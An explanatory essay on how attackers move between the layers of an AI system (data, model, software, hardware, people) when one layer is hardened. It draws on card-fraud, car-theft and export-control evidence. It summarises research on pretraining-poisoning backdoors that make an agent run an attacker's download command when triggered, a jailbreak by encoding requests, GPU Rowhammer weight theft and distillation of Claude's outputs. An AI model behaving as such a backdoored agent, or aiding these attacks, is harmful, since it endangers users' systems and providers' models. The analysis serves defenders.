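# How security risk moves between the layers of an AI system when one layer is hardened

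## The layers of an AI system and how attackers choose among them

The AI stack is everything that an AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, depends on: the data its model learned from, the model itself, the software and hardware infrastructure that runs it, and the people with passwords who maintain them. A layer is one part of the stack that an attacker can target, and a defender can protect, separately from the rest.

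Hardening a layer means adding controls so that a successful attack on it takes more resources or is less likely. Some attackers who meet a hardened layer give up, and others switch to a different layer, target or method. This switch is called migration. Criminologists, who encountered it in burglary and car theft, call it displacement. Migration matters for AI because the layers of one system usually belong to several organisations, such as a chip maker, a cloud provider, a model developer, the maintainers of a software library and the company that sells the finished product. Each tends to harden what it owns. If a defender counts only the attacks on its own layer, that count can fall to zero while the whole system stays almost as exposed as before.

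### An attack on each layer

Developers train language models on text scraped from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into a future model's training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm that could do. The researchers trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 0.1% came from planted documents. These documents looked ordinary. One, a note on a routine software fix, linked file paths containing the word "anthropic" to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer's command line. The largest model, with four billion parameters, got 32 tries at each test request. It issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of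 the requests that contained such a path, and almost never on requests without one. An attacker would have to plant a lot of text to do this, since 0.1% of that corpus is 100 million tokens. A cruder backdoor needs much less. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used about 250 documents to plant a backdoor that disabled models of up to 13 billion parameters when triggered.

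An attacker can target the model layer by typing a well-phrased request into the text box, without breaking into anything. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon but complies once the user puts the request in code.

The plainest software example in the same report is a model server that its operator left open to the internet without a password. A stranger can run up the owner's computing bill, copy the models or tamper with them. Yang and colleagues say that such risks work in mundane ways, but that the amount of unmonitored software with these risks is new.

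Hardware attacks take more skill. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues at the University of Toronto attacked a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electric charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips a bit there. The chip's page tables, which determine what memory each program may touch, are stored in the same memory. The researchers used a flipped bit to redirect one of their own program's entries to a page table, so the program could rewrite its own permissions and read or change anything on the chip. They copied a language model's weights (its trained parameters), cut the accuracy of other models from as much as 80% to zero, and took over the host computer. The attack assumes that the chip's error-correcting memory is off. Turning it on can slow the chip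 by up to 10% and takes about 6% of its memory. The researchers found two cloud providers that leave it off by default, which can expose their customers' models.

A theft at Google illustrates the people layer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material on its AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. On 20 August a federal judge overturned the espionage conviction but let the theft conviction stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted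 in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Ding was an insider with a valid login and did not need much skill to copy the files.

There is no agreed number of layers in an AI system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists seven: the foundation model, the agent's reasoning, its memory, its use of tools, its coordination with other agents, the surrounding ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. It leaves out the physical security of hardware. Yang and colleagues list four (infrastructure, the protocols and tools that connect an agent to other programs, agent behaviour, and the model), while Walden and Lynch's *The AI Tech Stack*, a policy primer from an investment firm, lists five (governance, application, infrastructure, model and data). None of these schemes gives people a layer of their own,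 though the Ding case alone is a fair argument for one. A list of data, models, software, hardware and people is coarser than Chu's, but it covers the routes an attacker could take.

Chu also states a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter that reads users' requests will not detect a flipped bit in a memory chip. This gives attackers a reason to move to another layer once one becomes difficult to attack. The theorem does not cover whether they will move, which depends on what moving is worth to them.

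### What an attacker weighs

Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, approached the question through rational choice theory, which treats a crime as the outcome of the offender's decisions. The simplest version for computer attacks fits on one line:

expected gain = chance of success × prize − cost of the attack

The attacker works out the expected gain from attacking each layer, chooses the layer with the largest, and gives up if none is above zero.

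Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, model a similar rule as a repeated game. In each round, the defender chooses what to protect, and the attacker exploits the cheapest remaining weakness if doing so is profitable. The defender can then fix that weakness in the next round. Their real-world example is the botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sends spam and hosts fraudulent websites. Attackers concentrate on the most careless internet providers and move on only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. In the game, the attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has to guess and so may harden the wrong layer first.

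*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) includes in the formula's cost the expense of finding victims worth attacking and of turning access into money, as well as the expense of breaking in. It also averages the gain over both failed and successful attempts. Finding worthwhile victims is hard. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a living. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. Turning access into money is also hard. Herley cites a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

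A weak layer can go unattacked for years because attackers prefer the most profitable layer, which need not be the one with the poorest defences. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of bank accounts that can occasionally be opened by someone who knows the name of the owner's dog. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers prefer the popular program even though its makers defend it better.

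Which attacks are profitable can change even when defenders do nothing. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will make neglected targets profitable by cheaply doing work that used to take a person's time. They searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, while a language model found more than 600 with fewer false alarms. The language model cost $60 to $100 to run and the scanner cost $1.50, so at those prices the language model made sense only for an attacker who could get a decent sum for each password. But the price of a given level of ability has been falling steeply, so a layer that is safe only because attacking it is tedious may not stay safe.

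### A worked example

An attacker can target three layers of a hypothetical company: its software, its people and its data. A successful attack through any layer wins the attacker 100, and each attempt costs the attacker 32. The chance of success is 50% through the software, 40% through the people and 30% through the data. The company is assumed to lose exactly what the attacker wins.

The company has six units of security budget, and each unit cuts an attacker's chance of success at one layer by five percentage points. It spends all six on software, which looks like the weak point.

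| | Software | People | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Attacker's expected gain before | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| Chance of success after | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Attacker's expected gain after | −12 | 8 | −2 |

Before the spending, the attacker chooses software and the company's expected loss is 50. Afterwards, the attacker would expect to lose by attacking software, so it moves to the people layer, where the company's expected loss is 40. The software team sees attacks on its layer stop altogether, but the company's expected loss has fallen by only a fifth.

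The first two units of the budget lower the attacker's chance of success through software to 40%, the same as through people. From that point the attacker can do just as well by going through the staff, so the other four units give no further protection. The same six units do better when the company spreads them across layers. The attacker never targets the data layer, even though the company spent nothing on it, because a 30% chance at a prize of 100 is worth less than the 32 the attack costs.

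The example assumes that the attacker knows all three chances before choosing. This is reasonable for visible controls, which an attacker can detect in advance, but an attacker who is unaware of a hidden control may stay with software and fail.

### The cost of switching

In the example, the attacker can also change layers without effort or expense. In practice, someone who has spent months learning to exploit a particular program has tools and habits that are of little use for bribing an employee. Switching cost is the time, skill or money an attacker must spend to change layer or method.

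Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, built a theory around this cost and checked it against data. Their attacker goes after large numbers of machines with an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Owners gradually install the patch that closes the flaw, so the number of machines still open to the exploit shrinks over time as

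N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of target machines, θ the share that had the flaw to begin with, λ the speed of patching and t the time elapsed. Writing a new exploit takes a large payment up front, while keeping the old one going costs little. The sensible course is to carry on with the old one until so few machines remain open to it that a new one would earn back its price. Owners make this easy: the paper cites a study in which it could take more than six months for 90% of machines to get a patch.

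If attackers do think this way, they should exploit the same flaw repeatedly and rarely write a second exploit for a version of a program that they can already break into. Allodi and colleagues found both patterns in records of two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec. The records concern mass attacks on ordinary computers, so they are not direct evidence about attackers who want a particular AI company's weights. Still, they make it unlikely that every blocked attacker immediately moves to the next layer.

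Adding a switching cost to the worked example means that further hardening can raise the company's expected loss. In this version, the attacker already has the tools for software, and moving to any other layer costs 6. After three units of hardening, software stands at 35% and yields a gain of 3. The people layer would yield 8, or 2 after the switching cost, so the attacker stays with software and the company's expected loss falls to 35. A fourth unit of hardening lowers software to 30%, where attacking it no longer yields a gain. The attacker moves to people, and the expected loss rises to 40. If switching had cost 10, the fourth unit would have ended the attacks, because the attacker would have gained nothing by staying or moving. A company deciding how far to harden one layer would want to know its attacker's switching cost, but it usually has little evidence about it.

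### Thieves and states

A thief who wants money will steal it from any company, so the thief compares one company's layers with each other and with every other company in reach. Suppose that, with free switching, another firm offers the thief an expected gain of 10. Two units of hardening on the first company's software are then enough to send the thief to the other firm, since the first company's software and people now yield 8 each.

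A state that wants one particular secret has no such alternative. If the secret is worth 1,000 to the state rather than 100, an attack still yields 168 through software, 268 through data and 368 through people after the company has put all six units into software. Hardening a single layer only changes which layer the state attacks. To make it give up, the company would have to reduce the chance of success to below 3.2% at every layer.

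Carlini and colleagues make much the same distinction between attackers who seek breadth, taking a little from each of millions of victims, and those who seek depth, taking a great deal from one. Herley shows why the difference matters for defence. The traditional rule in computer security is to block every possible attack, because a sufficiently motivated opponent will try them all. That rule holds for an asset of unlimited value, but it cannot hold for everybody, because two billion internet users would outnumber even two million full-time criminals by a thousand to one. An AI company has to consider both kinds of attacker, since it holds computing time and customer accounts that any thief could sell, as well as weights and chip designs that a government might want.

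They are hard to tell apart from outside. Prosecutors presented the Ding case as theft for the benefit of the Chinese government, but after an 11-day trial the judge held that the evidence did not prove it.

### What can follow hardening, and how anyone would know

After a defender hardens a layer, the attacker may migrate to another layer or, as the formula predicts when no remaining option is worthwhile, give up. Attacks may also become less common on layers or targets that nobody hardened, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. An attacker's poor information is enough to cause this. In the worked example, an attacker who hears that the company has tightened its software may assume that it has also trained its staff, and lower the estimated chance of fooling them from 40% to 30%. At that estimate, attacking the people layer is no longer worthwhile either, so the attacker leaves,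 even though the staff are as easy to fool as before. Criminologists have looked for both migration and diffusion in crime statistics for decades.

The outcomes are hard to tell apart in practice. Attackers who seem to have given up may have moved somewhere that nobody is monitoring. If attacks on an unprotected layer rise, attackers may have moved there from the hardened layer, or those attacks may have been growing anyway. How much a case can establish depends on its evidence, which falls into three grades.

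The strongest grade of evidence is a count of attacks on the hardened layer and on the alternatives, taken before and after the hardening, preferably with a comparison group that had no hardening. Only this grade can show how much of the risk moved.

A documented sequence of events is weaker evidence that hardening caused attackers to change course. Court papers, incident reports or company statements establish that a defender hardened something on a certain date and that attackers changed what they did afterwards. Sometimes the attackers' own messages explain why. More often, only the order of events is known, and the change may have other explanations.

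The laboratory demonstrations by Hu and colleagues, who poisoned documents, and Lin and colleagues, who flipped bits, show that an attacker shut out of other layers could come in through the data or the hardware. They do not show whether anyone has done so. The Ding case is a well-documented theft and shows that the people layer can fail. However, the Justice Department's account does not mention any hardening that pushed Ding towards copying files, so the case is not evidence that risk moved there from another layer.

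## Bank cards and stolen cars, where migration has been measured

Banks and insurers keep careful counts of fraudulent payments and stolen cars because victims claim their losses back. Their records can therefore provide before-and-after counts, the strongest grade of evidence.

### Chip cards in the United States

Until the mid-2010s, most American bank cards relied on a magnetic stripe. The stripe held the same account details at every purchase, so a criminal who copied it could make a working counterfeit card. A chip generates a new code for each transaction, which makes a copied code virtually useless. But the chip doesn't protect a purchase when a shopper types the card number into a website, because no terminal reads the chip.

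No single organisation controlled this defence. Banks issued the cards, merchants bought the terminals, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard wrote the rules. In 2011 and 2012 the networks announced a change in who paid for fraud in shops, as Hayashi recounts in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025). From 1 October 2015, a merchant without a chip terminal would bear the loss when a criminal misused a chip card in its shop. Until then, the bank had borne it.

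The Federal Reserve surveyed the card networks about the first year of the change, and *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports the results. Fraud rates are in basis points. One basis point is $1 of fraud in every $10,000 spent.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card value authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
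| Remote fraud (mostly online) | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud rate | 12.17 | 9.34 |
| Remote fraud rate | 15.45 | 18.71 |
| Overall card fraud rate | 13.55 | 13.46 |

Some of this is very likely migration. Counterfeit-card fraud, which chips make difficult, fell by 14% to $2.62 billion, while fraud that needs only an account number rose by 20% to $3.46 billion. Anyone who looked only at fraud in shops would have concluded that chips saved $770 million in a year, although total card fraud grew.

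However, remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, which is $400 million more than in-person fraud fell, so fraud moving from shops to online cannot explain the whole rise. Growth in online shopping accounts for most of the remaining $400 million. The amounts and rates in the table imply that remote spending grew by about 11%, which at the 2015 fraud rate would alone have added about $370 million of fraud.

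The remaining $800 million came from the higher fraud rate. That is close to the $770 million fall in fraud in shops, but the similar amounts don't establish that all of the in-person fraud moved online, because remote fraud was already getting worse before chips arrived. An earlier Federal Reserve survey, which Gerdes and colleagues also report, found that the remote fraud rate on debit cards rose from about 9.9 basis points in 2012 to 16.3 in 2015, when hardly any American payments used a chip. Whatever caused that rise may well have continued into 2016. Gerdes and colleagues suggest that criminals had a growing supply of online fraud techniques, and they warn that "limited inferences can be drawn from two years of data".

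In shops, the fraud rate fell even on payments that did not use chips, from about 12 basis points to 9.8. Chips authenticated only about a quarter of in-person spending in 2016. Criminals may have become wary of using a counterfeit card at any till, which would be a diffusion of benefits. Or the merchants with the most fraud may have installed chip terminals first, leaving safer shops in the group without chips. The totals cannot separate these explanations, and there was no comparison group of American merchants outside the networks' rules.

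### Later years and other countries

The 2016 jump in remote fraud does not appear in every part of the market. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, followed ordinary debit cards and found that their remote fraud rate rose gradually over the decade after the switch to chips, with no immediate surge. The Federal Reserve's totals for 2016 also include credit cards, which accounted for more than two-thirds of the fraud. The Federal Reserve has not published comparable estimates for all card types since, so it is unclear whether the jump lasted.

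Chips did not end counterfeiting either. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person credit and ordinary debit transactions used a chip card at a chip terminal. But on the debit networks that traditionally required a signature, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021, according to Hayashi's study of in-person fraud. Skimming probably contributed. Criminals attach a device to a cash machine or fuel pump to copy a card's stripe, then make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. When a terminal fails to read the chip, it may fall back on the stripe, because banks and merchants added the stronger control without removing the weaker one.

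Criminals could also use lost or stolen cards, which they did not need to copy. This kind of fraud nearly tripled on the same networks between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points. Many other countries had introduced chips together with a PIN, but the American signature networks did not require a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring a signature as well. On the networks that traditionally used PINs, counterfeit fraud fell to 1.7 basis points by 2021 and lost-or-stolen fraud rose only slightly.

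Hayashi (2026) found in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* that from 2021 to 2023, in-person fraud rates fell on the signature networks and rose on the PIN networks, while remote fraud rates kept rising on both. Fraud losses on debit cards from the larger banks rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Part of that increase came from a shift to remote purchases, which grew from about a tenth of debit transactions in 2009 to a third in 2023.

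The losses also moved from banks to merchants and cardholders. Banks absorbed 59.8% of debit fraud losses in 2011 and 28.3% in 2023. Merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, and cardholders' share from less than 2% to 21.8%. A bank that looked only at its own share could think the problem was shrinking.

*The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) looks at Britain, France and Australia, which adopted chip cards earlier than the United States. In Britain, counterfeit fraud had fallen to £24 million by 2017, while remote fraud stood at £409 million. King attributes the growth in remote fraud to criminals switching to it and people buying more online, the same two reasons suggested by the American figures. Most of the remaining counterfeit fraud on British cards took place abroad, presumably where the chip offered less protection.

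Australia provides a clearer sign of migration because it introduced its defences at different times. Merchants became liable for fraud at tills without chip terminals in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines did not have to accept chips until the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud rose after the change at the tills, because criminals could still use counterfeit cards at cash machines. It fell sharply in 2017, after the cash machine deadline. The timing fits migration better than it fits a general rise in crime, though King's figures are national totals and do not follow individual criminals.

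In France, banks and merchants later hardened the online channel too, by making more shoppers prove their identity. The remote fraud rate fell sharply in 2016 and 2017. Total card fraud fell by nearly 10% in 2017, while cheque fraud rose by 9%. King does not establish that card criminals turned to cheque fraud. The French figures show that the growth of remote fraud was not inevitable.

### Hidden and advertised car trackers

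Lojack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police or the company switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Economists have studied its effect on theft in two countries that introduced it in different ways.

In the United States, individual owners bought Lojack, and it wasn't visible from outside the car. It arrived in Massachusetts in 1986, in South Florida in 1988 and in a dozen markets by the end of 1994. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) used this gradual spread to compare car theft in places with and without the service. They found that Lojack was associated with a sharp fall in theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so there was no sign that car thieves had switched to them.

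The effect was large even though few cars had the device. In central cities, there was one fewer theft a year for every three Lojacks, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had a Lojack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, and made arrests three times as often. They could also follow the signal to workshops that strip stolen cars for parts, and Lojack helped them break up 53 of these in Los Angeles alone.

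In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive agreement to put the same device, Lojack, in certain new models at no extra charge. The programme began with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001, spread to three more states in 2002 and eventually included nine models. Ford dealers advertised it heavily. The transmitter was still hidden, but a thief could tell from the model and the state whether a new car was likely to have one.

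Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied theft reports to Mexican insurers from 1999 to 2004, together with sales figures for each model in each state. If thieves move from states with Lojack to states without it, theft rises in the states without it, and comparing the two sets of states overstates how well the device works. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for trends in each state and for the age of the cars.

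The risk of theft fell by 48% for cars with Lojack, or 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by 22 a year from a base of 42, an increase equal to 18% of the reduction. The increase was concentrated in states within about 320 kilometres, where the risk for those models rose by 156%. Farther away there was no clear change. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks thieves went to another state for the same model because of the trade in stolen parts, since a buyer who needs a door for a Windstar cannot use one from another make.

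The evidence that Lojack caused these changes is fairly strong. Thefts of the affected models were steady until the programme began, then changed, and Ford had chosen the models to increase sales, not in response to theft. But the 18% counts only one way that theft could have moved. Thieves could also have switched to other models in the Lojack states. There was no clear evidence that they did, but the data could not rule it out. The central estimate for those other models was a fall of 298 thefts a year, with a standard error of 236. The margin of error therefore includes a rise of about 160 thefts, more than the 119 that Lojack prevented.

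### What visibility changes

Visible and hidden controls have different effects because attackers act on expected gain. Suppose a stolen car is worth 100 to a thief and each attempt costs 85, including the risk of prison. One car in ten has a tracker. The thief gets away with 90% of cars without a tracker and 10% of cars with one.

If the trackers are visible, the thief avoids those cars and steals from the other 90%, with an expected gain of 5 per attempt. If they are hidden, the thief's chance of success with any car is 82% (a 90% success rate for nine cars in ten, and 10% for the tenth). This lowers the expected gain to −3, so the thief gives up, which protects the cars without trackers too.

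This only works if thieves know that some cars have trackers. If they had never heard of Lojack, they would go on stealing until enough of them were caught. A hidden control deters best when people know it exists but not where it is.

Mexican car owners had free tracking for a year and then had to pay about $100 annually, and only 60% renewed. Thieves could not tell from outside which owners had paid. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, so partial protection deterred thieves nearly as well as full protection. Ayres and Levitt had also found that the first few devices produced most of the reduction in theft. Gonzalez-Navarro notes, however, that thieves may not have known about the fee.

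Ayres and Levitt calculated that the buyer of a Lojack, a hidden control, received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because most of it went to other car owners in the area. They concluded that people would buy far too few. A visible control is easier to sell because it protects its owner, but it can do so partly by shifting crime to a neighbour. Owners who choose controls separately therefore have an incentive to choose the kind that moves crime around.

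The two Lojack studies do not completely isolate the effect of visibility, because they cover different countries and stolen-car markets and use different methods. Still, both involve the same device, and their results differ in the direction the calculation predicts.

### How often crime moves

Researchers have looked for displacement after hundreds of crime prevention projects besides those against car theft and card fraud. The best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), collected evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or lighting. It found 102 evaluations that had looked for displacement or diffusion, or that provided enough information for someone else to do so. These contained 574 observations.

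Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. They could calculate a project's overall result, after accounting for movement to nearby places, in only 13 studies. When crime moved in those studies, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the projects still helped. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly concluded that when police work was aimed at particular areas, displacement was "far from inevitable" and diffusion appeared more likely.

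The near-equal averages hide a difference that matters for a layered system. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down 572 of Guerette and Bowers's observations by the kind of movement researchers looked for.

| Possible movement | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
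| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only when researchers looked for effects in other places. In the remaining 300 observations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. The reassuring average therefore depends heavily on the observations of other places. An attacker who switches from an AI company's software to its staff changes target and method, and may not change place at all.

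All these percentages are rough. Reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that many of the original studies had designs too weak to establish it. Several observations often came from one project. The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved, so a study in which two burglaries moved counts the same as one in which two hundred did. Researchers can only find displacement where they look for it, and according to the Center's guide, offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

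### Measuring displacement with one number

The weighted displacement quotient compares the change in crime near a project with the change in the project's own area. It needs counts from three areas: the response area, where the project took place; a buffer area, where crime might plausibly move; and a comparison area, which neither the project nor any displaced crime should affect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as

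WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

where R, D and C are the numbers of crimes in the response, buffer and comparison areas, and b and a stand for before and after. Dividing by the comparison area removes changes that would have happened anyway. The bottom of the fraction measures the project's success and is negative if crime fell there relative to the comparison area. The top measures what happened next door.

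If the project succeeded, a positive quotient means that crime also fell in the buffer area, which suggests diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 suggests that some crime moved, but less than the project prevented. A quotient below −1 means that crime in the buffer area rose by more than the project prevented.

A project in Lancashire, England, provides a worked case. The police and their partners used enforcement, youth work, and better lighting and fencing in a poor neighbourhood of mostly rented homes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives these counts:

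| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Response area (R) | 207 | 110 |
| Buffer area (D) | 178 | 157 |
| Comparison area (C) | 308 | 318 |

The numerator is 157/318 − 178/308, or −0.084, and the denominator is 110/318 − 207/308, or −0.326. The quotient is about 0.26, so the buffer area gained about a quarter as much as the response area. The guide gives 0.411, but its own counts yield 0.26. If crime in the buffer area had risen to 200, the quotient would have been −0.16, and displacement would have cancelled about a sixth of the response area's gain.

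A related measure, the total net effect, expresses the result as a number of crimes prevented. If both areas had followed the comparison area's slight rise, they would have had about 398 crimes in total. They had 267, so the project prevented about 131.

The quotient depends heavily on the comparison area. Without one, the American chip-card figures would give 1.17 / −0.77, or about −1.5, which would suggest that chips did more harm than good. But this would treat the growth of online shopping and every other cause of remote fraud as effects of the chips. A proper comparison would need a country where online shopping grew at the same rate but people kept using magnetic stripes. The quotient also becomes erratic when there are few crimes or the project had little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

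### From cards and cars to AI systems

The reasons offenders move or stop should carry over to AI. The Center's guide says these depend on how motivated the offender is, what other targets and methods the offender knows, and what opportunities are nearby. Mexican thieves went to the next state for the models they already knew how to sell. American criminals with stolen card details could use them online, where the chip offered no protection. Similarly, someone with stolen passwords for an AI company would probably try them on its other services before learning to flip bits in a memory chip. The distinction between visible and hidden controls also applies, for example when a provider secretly alters a model's responses to a customer it suspects of copying the model.

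The percentages from the displacement reviews are much less useful because they come largely from ordinary local crime, in which many offenders act on an easy opportunity and stop when it disappears. The Center's guide says career criminals can be expected to move rather than give up. A state that wants one company's model weights is even less like an opportunistic offender, and it can pay people to learn a new method. A finding that displacement appeared in 26% of observations therefore does not mean there is a 26% chance that such an attacker will try another layer.

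Switching targets can also be easier on a network than on a street. A Mexican thief had to find and drive away a car in another state, and the effect faded with distance. An attacker can reach a company's website and its software suppliers from the same desk. Card fraud is the better guide here because criminals can use stolen details remotely and in bulk, and the American card data are less encouraging for defenders than the burglary studies. But some moves between AI layers remain difficult. The mass attackers whom Allodi and colleagues studied kept using old exploits while they were profitable, and attacking a graphics processor takes expertise that few password thieves have.

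The measurement is the hardest part to reproduce for AI systems. An owner notices a missing car, but a company whose weights or data have been copied still has the original and may not notice the theft. Serious thefts of this kind are also too rare for a stable before-and-after count. And when a provider introduces a new filter for every customer on the same day, there is no comparison group.

A provider could create one by switching the filter on for a random half of its accounts. It would then face the problem that Gonzalez-Navarro avoided in Mexico. Suppose each half normally receives 100 attacks, and the filter moves 50 attacks from the protected half to the other. The provider would count 50 attacks in the protected half and 150 in the other, and could conclude that its filter cuts attacks by two-thirds, even though the total would still be 200.

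## Chip export controls and the copying of model outputs

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. American AI companies and officials have since accused several Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models by collecting the models' answers in bulk. If the chip restrictions led to the copying, then hardening the hardware layer moved risk to the model layer. The US Commerce Department writes the chip rules, but Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers decide who may use their models and bear the loss when a competitor copies them.

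### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. A developer starts by writing questions about a skill it wants, such as fixing faults in computer code. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and discards the poor ones. It then trains the student to predict each stored answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

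loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(t)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p(t) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token at position t, having seen the question and the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gives a probability of 10% adds about 2.3 to the sum, while a token at 80% adds only about 0.2. After thousands of answers, the student becomes more likely to handle new questions of the same kind as the teacher would.

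Developers can train a model on a modest number of another model's answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

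A teacher model can also help a student model learn through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This requires a supply of tasks and scores. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers against set criteria, which would provide those scores. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such reasoning teaches the student a method as well as a result.

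Copied outputs can replace some computing power. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. Its developer would need about 1,000 attempts on its own chips to get one correct solution for training. A teacher model that succeeds half the time would supply one after about two requests, and it runs on another company's chips. A former Alibaba engineer made a similar point to Reuters, saying that a team short of computing power can reuse the result of one expensive query.

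But the developer still needs chips to train the student initially, to train it further on the answers and to run it for customers. The Shanghai researchers started with a 72-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained. A student also learns mainly the skills its developer asks about, and according to the Reuters review, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

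Distillation is also a partial substitute for stealing a model's parameters. Stealing them provides an exact copy that works immediately, but usually requires breaking into a well-guarded network or recruiting an insider. Distillation produces an imperfect copy through the same interface that any customer uses. The argument that hardening one layer pushed Chinese developers to another is about chip export controls, and there is little public evidence that they chose distillation because American companies had made their parameters harder to steal.

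### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The restrictions did not tighten steadily. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the changes up to September 2025, and law firms have described the later ones.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Tighter |
| 2023 | Controls on the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had modified for China | Tighter |
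| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan, including limits on rented computing | Tighter, but dropped in May |
| By May 2025 | Licence required for the H20, another chip made for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | H20 sales approved, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licence required for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

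Nvidia was the first to respond to the controls. After the 2022 rule, it slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower version in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used for its language model. When the Commerce Department extended the controls to the H800, Nvidia designed the H20. Chinese companies also had time to stockpile chips because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the slow process of writing a rule can warn buyers that it is coming.

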